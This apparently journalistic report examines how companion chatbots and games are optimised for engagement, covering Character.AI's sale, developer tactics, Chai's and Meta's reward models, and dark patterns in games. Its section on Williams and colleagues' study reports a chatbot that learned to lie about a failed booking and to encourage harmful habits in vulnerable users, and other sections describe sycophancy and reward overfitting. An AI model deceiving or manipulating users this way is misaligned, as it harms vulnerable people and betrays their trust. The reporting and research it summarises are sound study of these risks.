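By the end of the auction the price had more than tripled. On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid worth over $32 million. Disney got its licence for $20 million. The winning bid included $24.7 million in cash and covered 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court still has to approve both deals, and *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gives the hearing dates as 7 and 8 December.

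The bid comes to about $2.70 per monthly user, or six months of the app's income. It is about 3% of the 2023 valuation, although the two numbers measure different things. Investors in 2023 were buying a share in a growing company with famous founders and its own models. The buyer in 2026 was getting an app that lost money, from a seller in a hurry, with most of the staff gone.

The wider market was growing while Character.AI failed. Companion apps earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). These sales figures show that people are willing to pay for companions, but not how many of the apps make a profit.

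### Small developers on what they are trying to do

Developers who run an app alone tend to be blunter than large companies, which choose their words carefully in filings. Four such developers spoke to reporters for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (June 2026).

Minh Luong built OpenCharacter by himself in London and has since sold it. He told the reporters that the aim was to "just maximise engagement" and that all the incentives favour designs that make people spend longer on an app. He said the average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day on it, while the top 1% spent three to four hours. If his figures are right, that top 1% accounted for only about 6% to 8% of total time on the app. An app like this would therefore lose little of its total use if it capped everyone at two hours a day.

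By contrast, Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI from his flat in Paris, said "the game is to restrict as much free usage as possible." Seewa allows ten free messages a day and charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month for a subscription. Users can design a character's body for free but have to pay when they click "create". Campo said this frustration was deliberate.

Campo also built a system that emails users who have been silent for several days. Each message is based on the user's last conversation, and he gave the example "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" The emails imitate a friend's concern to bring back people who might subscribe. Seewa's site tells users that their conversations stay between them and their companion, but Campo can read all of them.

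His tactics show what a developer may try, but there is little sign that they work. When he spoke to the Bureau, Seewa had nearly 400 users and around 5,000 messages in total, and earned about $100 a month. That is roughly a dozen messages per user, and at most eight subscribers at the lower price.

Dennis Colley's HereHaven, based in Canada, gives everyone unlimited free messages and charges for longer replies, more personas and several chats with the same character. Colley said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app in Romania with his wife, warned that a developer who cares only about money will drop all guardrails, but he also thought stronger age checks would drive users away. Both men's comments fit the argument that when one company restrains itself, some of its users move to rivals.

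Luong wanted users to spend more time, while Campo wanted less free use and more subscriptions. The difference is probably due to who pays for the computing. OpenCharacter let users connect their own AI models, so the app's owner could pay little or nothing for a long chat. Campo has to pay for each free message himself. The four developers who agreed to talk are too few to represent the industry, but their methods closely matched their costs.

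### Messages that the chatbot sends first

Meta has worked on a more cautious version of Campo's emails. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines from Alignerr, a contractor helping to train chatbots on Meta's platforms to message users first and refer to earlier conversations. The guidelines allowed a bot to send a follow-up only within 14 days of a conversation, and only to someone who had sent it at least five messages. The bot was supposed to stop if the user didn't reply. Meta confirmed that it was testing the feature.

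The guidelines listed better retention as one purpose of the messages, alongside being useful to the user. This is direct evidence of intent, which is rare for a company of Meta's size, but it doesn't show how many people came back because of the messages. Bots would also stop messaging anyone who had ignored them once, whereas an app designed only to increase return visits might keep trying.

Meta has less need than Character.AI to make its chatbots pay for themselves, because it can cover their costs from its advertising business. Since December 2025, it has also used people's conversations with its AI in most countries to choose the ads they see. A chat can therefore earn Meta money later, through ads on Instagram or Facebook, without a subscription or an ad inside the chat.

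### Denials

Some companies deny that they try to maximise the time people spend. OpenAI promised in August 2025 not to optimise for time in ChatGPT, and repeated the promise when it introduced ads. In the 2025 statement, it said that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do, and that it also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because people come back to a useful product.

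Both parts can be true, because a company that sells subscriptions benefits more from regular visits than from long ones. OpenAI can therefore stop targeting time spent while losing little revenue. Selling ads makes the promise not to target time more expensive to keep.

Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, warned in a TED talk that AI companions designed to maximise engagement could be dangerous, and proposed that developers aim for human flourishing instead. She may well mean it, since Replika depends mainly on subscriptions and has little to gain from very long sessions. But a company can make money from users' attachment without lengthening sessions, for example through the paid voice messages that Muldoon and Parke criticised.

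## Company research on optimising games and chatbots for engagement

Engineers at Electronic Arts, Chai and Meta have published papers on how to make people use a game or a chatbot more. The procedure is much the same in each. The engineers choose a behaviour they can count, train a model to predict it, and change the product in whatever way gives the best predicted result. Most of the papers also report randomised tests on real users, but these may make the methods look slightly more effective than they are, because companies have more reason to publish successes than failures.

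### Choosing opponents to keep players

Competitive online games usually pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that close matches are the most fun. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), from the large games publisher Electronic Arts (EA) and two universities, questioned that assumption in *EOMM* (short for "engagement optimized matchmaking"). They found that in one of EA's popular games, a player's risk of churn (ceasing to play) depended heavily on the results of their last three matches.

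| Last three results, oldest first | Players who then stopped for at least a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | About 2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Players were least likely to leave after a win that ended a losing run. They were more likely to leave after a third straight win, and almost as likely to leave after a loss that followed two wins as after a third straight loss. These are correlations, and someone who loses three times in a row may have been about to leave anyway.

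Suppose Ann has lost her last two matches and Ben has won his last two. If Ann beats Ben, her risk of leaving is 2.7% and his is 4.9%, a total of 7.6%. If Ben wins, the total is 8.8%. Ignoring draws, the expected total is 8.2% if they are evenly matched and about 7.8% if Ann has an 80% chance of winning. A system that minimises churn will therefore tend to match Ann with an opponent she can beat and Ben with one he will probably lose to.

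EA's method makes this calculation for every pair of waiting players, then looks for the set of pairings with the lowest total risk. Just 20 players can be paired in more than 650 million ways, so checking every set is impractical. Finding the best set is a minimum-weight perfect matching problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly.

Fair matches, which pair players of equal skill, are the best choice only under certain conditions. They are ideal if churn depends only on the next result and two players who draw are less likely to leave than a winner and a loser. If draws bore people, fair matches are the worst policy. If churn depends only on what happened before the match, the choice of opponent makes no difference.

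Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches. They trained a model to predict whether a player would stop for at least eight hours, then simulated 10,000 rounds of matchmaking at each of five player pool sizes. With 200 to 500 players waiting, their method kept about 0.7% more players per round on average than skill-based matching. With only 100 waiting, skill-based matching kept about 1% more. They also calculated that a 0.7% advantage would grow to 15% over 20 matches, but that assumes the advantage stays the same in every match among people keen enough to play 20 matches in eight hours.

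The bigger weakness is that the same churn model both selected the pairings and determined which simulated players left. The simulation therefore shows that the method finds pairings with a low predicted risk of players leaving. Real players might react differently, especially if they noticed that an easy win tended to follow two defeats. The paper reports no live test, so it isn't evidence that EA has matched players this way in any game. It also notes that a company could use the same method to maximise playing time or spending.

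### Adjusting difficulty without telling players

EA did run a live test of a related idea. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that makes a mobile puzzle game easier or harder for each player. Players swap coloured pieces to line up three or more of the same colour, and must pass each level to unlock the next.

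After every round, a player wins and moves up, loses and tries again, or quits. The system tries to maximise the number of rounds she plays before she quits or finishes the game:

Expected rounds = 1 + (chance she wins and stays × rounds expected from the next level) + (chance she loses and stays × rounds expected from the next attempt)

The 1 counts the current round. EA estimated the chance of quitting at each level and attempt from earlier players' records, treating a week without play as quitting. The system can then work backwards from the final level to calculate the best chance of winning to give the player in each round.

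The system sometimes makes the game harder to keep people playing. In an invented example, a player who doesn't quit will play 20 more rounds after winning a level, or 21 after losing, because she still has to pass that level. If 2% of players quit after a win and 3% after a first loss, a win leads to an average of 19.6 further rounds (98% of 20) and a loss to 20.4 (97% of 21), so the system gives her the hardest board available. By her tenth failure, perhaps 15% of players quit after another loss. A loss then leads to an average of only 17.9 further rounds, so the system gives her the easiest board.

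EA could change the difficulty without changing the rules because the game had 100 possible starting boards for each level. On one level, players won 75% of the time with the easiest board and 15% with the hardest. Xue and colleagues wanted the adjustment to be invisible, since players who noticed the help would feel less proud of winning. EA patented a version of the technique in 2019, according to Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323*.

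The A/B test lasted about six months, during which EA raised the share of players with adjusted boards from 10% to 70%. After correcting for the size of the groups, those players spent 4.4% to 9.0% more total time on the game each day, depending on the phase and the type of phone. That total reflects both how many people kept playing and how long they played. Revenue didn't change significantly. Xue and colleagues say this was probably because the players whom the system kept from leaving were unlikely to spend much.

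A similar test at another company did raise revenue. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, analysed data on about 330,000 players of a free puzzle game who had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. The company gave about 42% of them easier boards, with the easiest going to those who had played least. On the first day these players averaged 6.8 rounds, compared with 5.6 for the others, and 32% returned the next day, compared with 29.5%. Over 30 days their overall engagement was about 20% higher.

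Easier boards raised the number of rounds in which players spent money by about a fifth on the first day. The company had expected them to reduce sales, because it sold "extras" that helped people pass difficult levels. Players were about 11% less likely to use an extra in any given round, but they played more rounds and were more willing to pay at the game's "gates", where they had to wait five days or spend about $1 to continue.

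In this game, one design change caused people to play and spend more, a causal link that Roblox's accounts can't show. EA may have seen no such effect because it adjusted the boards for all players rather than only for those who were drifting away. Neither result shows that the extra play was bad for anyone. Many players would want an easier puzzle, although they might object to a hard one chosen to keep them from finishing too soon.

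### Chai's method of choosing replies

Chatbots offer far more scope for this kind of optimisation, because a language model can answer the same message in countless ways. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai used its customers' behaviour to choose between replies. The chatbot was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and is tiny by today's standards. Chai had trained it further on novels, after finding that training on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

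The method starts by labelling old chatbot replies according to whether the user kept talking. Chai sets a number, K, and labels a reply 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and 0 otherwise. For example, if K = 2 and a conversation has ten chatbot replies, Chai labels the first eight 1 and the last two 0, because the user sent only one message after the ninth reply and none after the tenth.

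Chai then trains a reward model on millions of these labelled replies, leaving the chatbot itself unchanged. The reward model uses the recent conversation and a possible reply to estimate the probability that the user will keep talking. When a user sends a message, the chatbot writes several replies, usually four, and the reward model scores each one. The user sees only the reply with the highest score.

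The labels are easy to collect because nobody has to read the conversations, but they don't show whether a user left because she was bored or because she had to catch a bus. A kind "good night" nearly always comes at the end of a conversation, so it will usually get a 0. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to give low scores to any reply that lets a conversation end. A chatbot might then learn to discourage goodbyes without anyone intending it, although Irvine and colleagues didn't test whether theirs did.

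Chai tested the method on live users and measured conversation length by the number of messages the user sent. Conversations with the best version were up to 70% longer than those with a chatbot without a reward model. In a separate 30-day test, Chai compared reward models that predicted different things, giving each to its own group of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
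|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The 70% increase in conversation length and the rise of over 30% in retention come from different tests, although the paper's summary presents the first as leading to the second. The version that raised retention by 30.3% made conversations only 16.8% longer. The retention figures are also relative, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% rise would bring that to about 13%.

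The results in the table give a company little reason to prioritise long conversations. Predicting which replies people would reject barely lengthened conversations, but it improved retention twice as much as predicting whether people would keep talking. Users probably reject replies because they are bad, and people seem more likely to return to a chatbot that gives fewer bad replies.

Chai also trained reward models on users' star ratings. A model that predicted four-star ratings, the highest available, lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. The replies that keep users talking may not be the ones they rate most highly. Another possible explanation is that 84% of all ratings were four stars, so the top rating carried little information.

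Each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added only about 5.

Computing costs also limited how many replies Chai generated for each message, and it stayed with choosing from four. Choosing from 16 lengthened conversations by about 14%, but meant generating four times as many replies. Each extra second of delay also shortened conversations by about 3%.

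The paper reads like a draft and has an X in place of a few numbers, so the smaller differences deserve some caution. But Chai randomly assigned users and followed at least 10,000 in each group for the retention tests. The difference between the best version and no reward model was much larger than the margin of error.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, March 2026) gives a much fuller account of how a large company does this. Meta lets people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper covers 15 versions of the model behind those characters, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. All were based on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's own language model. The stated goal was to increase the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement.

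Meta couldn't train the chatbot on engagement directly, because engagement shows up only after people have used a new version for days. It needed a score for each reply. The main score came from a preference model, a type of reward model that learned from paid annotators. They looked at two possible replies and chose the more engaging one. The model gives each reply a number, and the difference between the numbers determines how likely an annotator is to prefer the first:

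Probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A reply that scores one point higher than its rival should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win about 88%.

Meta also trained "user signal models" on what real users did after a reply. One, called p(continue), estimated the probability that a user would send another message within ten minutes. This is similar to Chai's label with K = 1, but with a time limit. Others predicted whether the user would react with a heart, react with a thumbs-up, or complain.

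Meta used these scores at two stages of training. In the first, called rejection sampling, Meta took messages from recent conversations and had its models write several replies to each. If the best reply scored high enough, Meta added it to a set of examples for the chatbot to imitate. Because Meta chooses the best replies during training, it doesn't have to pay to generate several replies to every message a user sends and choose among them, as Chai does.

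Reinforcement learning followed a short round of corrections for safety and style. The chatbot wrote several replies to the same message, the preference model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Recent conversations worked best as training data. In one A/B test, a model trained on them achieved 10.6% more depth than one trained on conversations with older versions of the chatbot.

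Meta kept the user signals out of reinforcement learning because the chatbot could exploit them too easily. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot thanked them or wished them good night, so a model trained to get thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. They rarely gave one to a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer. Meta used only p(continue) and the thumbs-up model, and only to help choose examples for rejection sampling.

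### Breadth, depth and the seven-day tests

For each new version, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test, usually with about 10% of users on the new model and another 10% on the current one. It then compared two averages:

Breadth = the average, across all users in the group, of the share of the test period in which each was active

Depth = total engagement ÷ the number of users who engaged at all

In a hypothetical group of four people, activity is counted in days and engagement in messages. One person talks to the chatbot on all seven days of a week and sends 200 messages, another talks to it on three days and sends 40, and the other two never open it. Breadth is the average of 100%, 43%, 0% and 0%, or about 36%. Depth is 240 messages divided by two people, or 120. If a better version leads a third person to send six messages on one day, breadth rises to 39% but depth drops to 82. Nobody has used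 the chatbot less, so depth can change just because different people are using the product.

After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight versions, seven of which increased both breadth and depth. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. The largest increase in depth was 19.4%. Because Meta assigned users at random, these results are strong evidence that changes to a chatbot can increase how much people use it, at least for a week. A longer test might show smaller gains as the novelty wore off, or larger ones as people formed habits.

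Some of the gains came from new features rather than better conversation. Letting users ask for pictures increased breadth by 1.7%. The next version, in which the chatbot could send pictures without being asked, added another 2.1%, although it included other improvements too.

These results cannot be converted into hours, because Nie and colleagues define depth only in terms of a "nonnegative aggregate engagement measure", which could mean messages, minutes or something else, and give percentage changes without the starting level. If depth means time, an 18.2% increase would add less than a minute a day for someone who chats for five minutes, and about 22 minutes for someone who chats for two hours.

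### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%, although it had looked like the best version yet by one of Meta's internal measures. Before launching a model, Meta uses reward models to compare its replies with the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers.

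The explanation is overfitting. A reward model only approximates what people like, and it is most reliable for replies similar to those it learned from. If training pushes the chatbot too hard towards high scores, it starts producing replies that score well because of the reward model's mistakes, so scores can rise even when people don't like the replies better. Version 12 also used far more emojis, which Meta reduced in later versions.

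Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within that limit, and engagement rose again.

This safeguard protects engagement, however, so a version that kept people talking by making them anxious or dependent could pass it. Nie and colleagues describe the characters as serving "entertainment, social connections and well-being". The measures they set out track whether the chatbot lectures people, refuses harmless requests or repeats itself, but none tracks overuse or well-being. Meta also filters unsafe messages and has people try to provoke harmful replies before a launch, but those checks concern what the chatbot writes. If depth measures time or messages, a lonely user who talks to a polite character for six hours would count as a success on depth.

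### Manipulation that nobody intended

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how badly this kind of training could go wrong. They trained a small version of Llama 3 to win approval from users simulated by other language models, without telling it to deceive or manipulate anyone.

In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly to news of an error. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits such as drug use, and it learned to encourage those habits because the users rewarded it for doing so.

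Most real people wouldn't reward that, so Williams and colleagues changed the mix of users. In the most extreme version, only 2% were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from their background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the others proper advice. This would be hard to catch by sampling, because someone who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

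Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing unusual in these models. Adding safety training helped only a little. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead.

The experiment shows that a training method can lead a chatbot to find and exploit vulnerable users without any instruction to do so, but it can't show how often that happens in real products. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users so that some would reward bad behaviour, and made the vulnerable ones easy to identify. Real people give less consistent feedback, and vulnerable ones are harder to identify. But a companion app that stores months of intimate conversation may have much more information about a user than this chatbot had.

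### OpenAI's withdrawn update

A milder version of the problem reached ChatGPT's users through an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

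The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this reward, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. An earlier OpenAI statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users were rating single answers, but the problems caused by flattery build up over many conversations.

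Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the model had done well in standard evaluations, none of which specifically tested for flattery, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches even when A/B results look good.

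The case is good evidence that rewarding a chatbot for users' approval can contribute to flattery in a real product, though OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It isn't evidence that OpenAI was trying to make people stay longer, or that the flattery would have had that effect.

### How A/B tests select for retention

A/B tests can increase a product's retention even when nobody trains the model for it. Suppose a company tests 20 changes to its chatbot in a year, none of them intended to affect retention. By chance, ten raise retention by 1% each and ten lower it by 1% each. If the company launches only the ten that raise it, retention will be about 10% higher by the end of the year.

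Some of those ten changes will have made the chatbot more useful, but others may have made it more flattering or more likely to end every answer with a question. The company can't distinguish between them unless it also measures something else. Meta used the same kind of test on its training methods, and switched to a different form of reinforcement learning after the new form increased breadth by 1.5%.

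Selecting updates by A/B test is a weak method compared with training on a reward model. An A/B test informs one decision about one update, while a reward model can score millions of replies. A company would need a very long run of tests to produce the detailed, targeted behaviour that Williams and colleagues found, if tests alone could produce it at all. But a company can use both methods, as Meta did, and then keep whatever behaviour the training produces, provided the A/B test shows that people keep coming back.

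In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in A/B tests, alongside ratings and users' preferences between answers. It later promised not to optimise for time spent, but a company can leave time out of its training goals and still favour updates that people use more. Whether OpenAI does so depends on how much weight it gives to usage when the measures conflict, which outsiders can't see.

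### Learning from what users write

Newer research tries to learn from what users say in a conversation, not just from whether they continue it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) train models on what users write after an unsatisfactory answer. If someone replies that an explanation was too technical, the method produces a simpler version and trains the model to prefer it. Such a reply is much more informative than a thumbs-down, and the method rewards the model for fixing a problem rather than for prolonging the conversation.

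Jin and colleagues also propose a reward model that uses each user's long-term history. In their tests, both methods made models better at following instructions and adapting to individual users. A companion app could use the same approach to learn that one user likes short answers and another hates being called "dear". It could also learn that a user responds best to flattery. The method's effect would depend on whether the company rewarded the chatbot for needing fewer corrections or for keeping that user talking.

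## Audits of games: the features that bring players back and keep them playing

Few game companies publish experiments like EA's, but anyone can install and examine their games. Researchers who do this find that free games are full of features likely to bring players back. An audit can show that a game contains a daily reward or a timer, but not how much longer people play because of it.

### Four kinds of dark pattern

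The usual classification of dark patterns in games starts from *Dark Patterns in the Design of Games* (Zagal, Björk and Lewis, 2013), which sorts the patterns by whether a player unexpectedly loses time, money or social capital (her standing and relationships with other people).

Temporal patterns take up more or less time than players expected. One is "grinding", or repeating a dull task to make progress. Another is "playing by appointment", in which people have to play at times set by the game. In FarmVille, a farming game on Facebook, crops took a fixed time to ripen and then withered if the player didn't harvest them soon enough.

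Monetary patterns lead players to spend more than they expected, for instance to skip a delay the designers added. Social patterns use players' relationships. For example, a FarmVille player needed at least eight "neighbours" to get far without paying. One woman joined because a friend asked her to, then recruited her husband, two of her sisters, her reluctant child and the child's fiancée.

The website DarkPattern.games, where players rate mobile games, added a fourth category for psychological patterns. These patterns exploit common biases, such as the tendency to value something more after putting work into it. Zagal and colleagues had treated "psychological tricks" as a borderline case, because designers also use psychology to make games more fun.

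Zagal and colleagues call a pattern dark only if the designer means to cause a bad experience. Outsiders can rarely check the designer's intent, and European Union law covers practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect".

### What the audits found

For *The Prevalence and Co-occurrences of Dark Patterns*, Chen, Wang and Xiao (2026) played the 50 free games that earned the most on Google Play in the United States in June 2025, spending about an hour on each. Four types of dark pattern each appeared in more than 80% of the games: psychological manipulation, playing by appointment (which included waiting timers), purchases that players use up, and invented currencies used in place of real prices. The games averaged more than six separate instances of psychological manipulation, and those with more instances also tended to have more appointments and more ways to pay.

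In an earlier audit, *First Contact with Dark Patterns and Deceptive Designs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined what new players encounter in 18 popular free games, nine from China and nine from Japan. Most sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes. They counted an average of 21 game-specific dark patterns per game, including about eight monetary, six psychological, five temporal and two social ones. Across the 18 games, they found 20 cases of season passes that demanded too much time and 19 of daily rewards.

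Zhang and colleagues found no waiting timers, perhaps because designers avoid making players wait before they are interested in the game. The two audits' totals by category aren't comparable, because Chen, Wang and Xiao counted fear of missing out as psychological, while Zhang and colleagues counted it as social.

In a much larger study, *Level Up or Game Over*, Niknejad, Mildner and colleagues (2024) collected 85,388 reports of dark patterns that players had submitted to DarkPattern.games. Of the 1,496 rated games, only 161 (11%) had no reports.

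These numbers require careful interpretation. The average game that the site classed as "dark" had 31 monetary reports, but no category on the site has more than 12 kinds of pattern, so the totals must include many reports of the same pattern. Popular games will collect more of these repeat reports. Most of the more than 52,000 games listed on the site had no ratings, and people who visit a site about dark patterns may go there to complain.

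About 97% of the games the site called "dark" were free to download, compared with 53% of those it called "healthy". That gap is to be expected, given how free games make money.

Smaller audits have similar findings. *Playful but Persuasive* (2025) reports nearly six deceptive patterns per app in 20 popular apps for children. *Unfair practices and manipulative designs in online games and on gaming platforms* (2025), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), found dark patterns in all five online games and platforms checked, including countdowns and rewards for playing daily. *Designing for monetization* (Gutiérrez-Manjón, Gómez-García and Bonales-Daimiel, 2026) examined nine of the highest-earning games of 2024 and found a higher density of such features on phones than on consoles.

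Some headline figures depend on very broad definitions. According to GamesHub's *95% of Aussies have been subject to dark patterns in video games*, about 95% of 800 Australian adults surveyed had encountered a dark pattern in a game. One of the patterns they identified most often was freemium pricing itself, which many players are happy with.

### What each feature does to playing time

The table lists each feature's expected effects on session length, return visits and spending. Companies and researchers have measured only some of these effects.

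| Feature | Time per session | Days or visits | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily login rewards and streaks | Little change | More days | Little direct effect |
| Energy timers | Shorter | More visits per day | Higher, if players pay to skip the wait |
| Season passes that expire | Longer for players who fall behind | More days | Higher, mainly from selling the pass |
| Loot boxes | Little change, unless playing earns boxes | Little change, unless playing earns boxes | Higher |
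| Limited-time events | Longer during the event | More days during the event | Higher during the event |
| Obligations to a team | Longer | More days, often at set times | Slightly higher |

A **daily login reward** gives the player something for opening the game. Pixel Poppers' *How Engagement Rewards Backfire* (2018) explains the theory that people will open the game to collect the reward even on days when they don't feel like playing, and once it is running they may as well play for a while. A streak adds a penalty for absence. If the reward grows each day and resets after a missed day, someone on day 29 has much more to lose than someone on day 2.

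Such rewards can make a product look busier than it is. Suppose a login reward brings 20 extra people a day, for two minutes each, to the imaginary app from earlier, which had 200 daily users averaging an hour each. Daily users rise by 10%, but total time rises by only 0.3%, and the average time per daily user falls to 55 minutes.

Points and levels can increase use even in products that aren't games. *Driving Mobile App User Engagement through Gamification* analysed the daily activity of 18,952 users of a market research app and found that game-like rewards raised engagement beyond the effect of the app's conventional rewards.

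**Energy timers** limit how much someone can play at once. In Candy Crush Saga, a puzzle game, a player has five lives, loses one each time she fails a level, and gets one back every half hour. If she runs out, she is back to five after two and a half hours, and waiting longer doesn't add more. Running out ends her session, but she gets more lives in total if she returns several times a day.

A timer also lets the company sell players a way to skip the wait. In the strategy game Clash of Clans, a player waiting for a cannon upgrade can finish it at once for one jewel, and the screen shows no price in real money (vzbv, 2025). Some games make the wait worse over time. In SimCity Social, a player's city grew faster than her supply of energy, so she could do less and less of what she wanted without paying or waiting. A timer may well reduce total hours of play, since some players would otherwise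 have kept playing all evening.

A **season pass**, which most games call a battle pass, is a list of rewards that players unlock by earning experience points (XP) before a season ends. Players usually get some rewards free and pay for the rest. According to Epic Games' *Fortnite Battle Pass* (2026), Fortnite's pass costs 800 V-Bucks, the game's currency, and a player can earn up to 800 back. Someone who buys one pass can therefore avoid paying for later ones by playing enough each season to earn back the V-Bucks.

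*Battle Passes*, from the industry newsletter Deconstructor of Fun, recommends passes partly because developers can release a pass's missions gradually to keep players coming back. It also says many players buy only the pass in a given month.

A battle pass can make money without attracting more players. *The Battle Pass*, a study of the team game Dota 2, found that the pass had little or no effect on how many people took up the game, even as it became more profitable. Valve, which makes Dota 2, said that most players never bought one, according to GamingOnLinux's *Valve moving away from the Battle Pass in Dota 2* (2023). Those who did buy one may still have played more.

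A **loot box** contains a random reward. If a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the character a player wants, she will need 100 boxes on average, which cost $200. But about 37% of players who open 100 boxes won't get the character. Previous failures don't improve the odds on the next box, although many players feel they are due a win. Zhang and colleagues also found games that gave a free draw to players who bought ten at once, and games that let people who disliked the gamble buy a rare item outright for far more than the gamble would have cost.

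Loot boxes mainly raise spending, but they can also prolong use when people earn them by playing. Zagal and colleagues didn't count gambling as a dark pattern, because they assumed gamblers had made an informed choice. That assumption is hard to defend when the player is twelve or the odds are unclear.

**Limited-time events** offer rewards that may not come back, so players who wait may miss them. They also add new content, which makes it hard to tell whether the content or the deadline brought players back. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Drives Engagement in $116 Billion Mobile Gaming Industry* describes a three-year study of more than 15,000 players of a Chinese game, which found that playing time rose nearly 33% in the week after a player got a new character. Some of that increase may be because people get new characters when they are already planning to play more.

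**Obligations to a team** are the hardest of these features to ignore, because stopping affects other people. A player who leaves halfway through a match lets down her teammates, and a group that meets at eight on Tuesdays expects her every week. In the same Chinese game, though, belonging to a clan was associated with only 4% more playing time and nearly 3% more purchases. The effect could be larger in games that depend more on fixed teams.

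### How many hours a season pass takes

Before the fantasy action game Diablo IV came out in 2023, associate game director Joe Piepiora estimated that its battle pass would take roughly 80 hours to complete, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Diablo 4’s seasonal story content isn’t ‘a new campaign’*. GGRecon's *Diablo 4 Season 1 Battle Pass* reports that the developers gave an average of 75 hours for the first season, which lasted about three months. That is 50 minutes a day over 90 days.

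| When the player plays | Days available | Time needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every day of the season | 90 | 50 minutes |
| Five days a week | 64 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Weekends only | 26 | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| Every day, starting with 30 days left | 30 | 2 hours 30 minutes |

Fifty minutes a day is not extreme, and someone who already plays for an hour will finish the pass without changing her habits. Someone who usually plays for 40 minutes has a reason to add ten more, while someone who plays for ten will probably give up or never buy the pass. So the pass puts the most pressure on people who are just short of finishing, especially near the end of a season.

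The demands also add up across games. When the shooter VALORANT came out in 2020, players calculated that its two-month pass would take well over 200 hours. A developer replied that it would take about 100, according to Mein-MMO's *Valorant*. Even 100 hours comes to about 1 hour 40 minutes a day, so finishing passes like these in both games at once would take two and a half hours a day.

A company can change how many hours a pass takes to finish by changing how quickly players earn XP. At the start of Fortnite's Chapter 7, which ran into 2026, Epic cut weekly quest XP from 170,000 to 134,000, according to Insider Gaming. A player who earned all her XP from these quests would have to complete about 27% more of them to finish the pass, if it required as much XP as before.

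Making a pass slower to complete can backfire. After a similar change in an earlier season, one Fortnite player complained that he used to play for an hour or two every day but now played one or two matches, finished his daily tasks and found "nothing left to do". In *Fortnite players lament the battle royale is becoming a chore*, Lewis quotes another player who said the game was becoming a chore. Two complaints don't establish a trend, but they show how daily tasks can give players a reason to stop as well as to start.

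### The cases against Epic Games and the maker of Genshin Impact

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has brought cases against two large game companies over some of these practices. In December 2022, Epic Games agreed to pay $520 million to settle two complaints about Fortnite. This included $245 million for customer refunds, a record according to *Investigating Players' Perceptions of Deceptive Design Practices within a 3D Gameplay Context* (King, Fitton and Cassidy, 2023).

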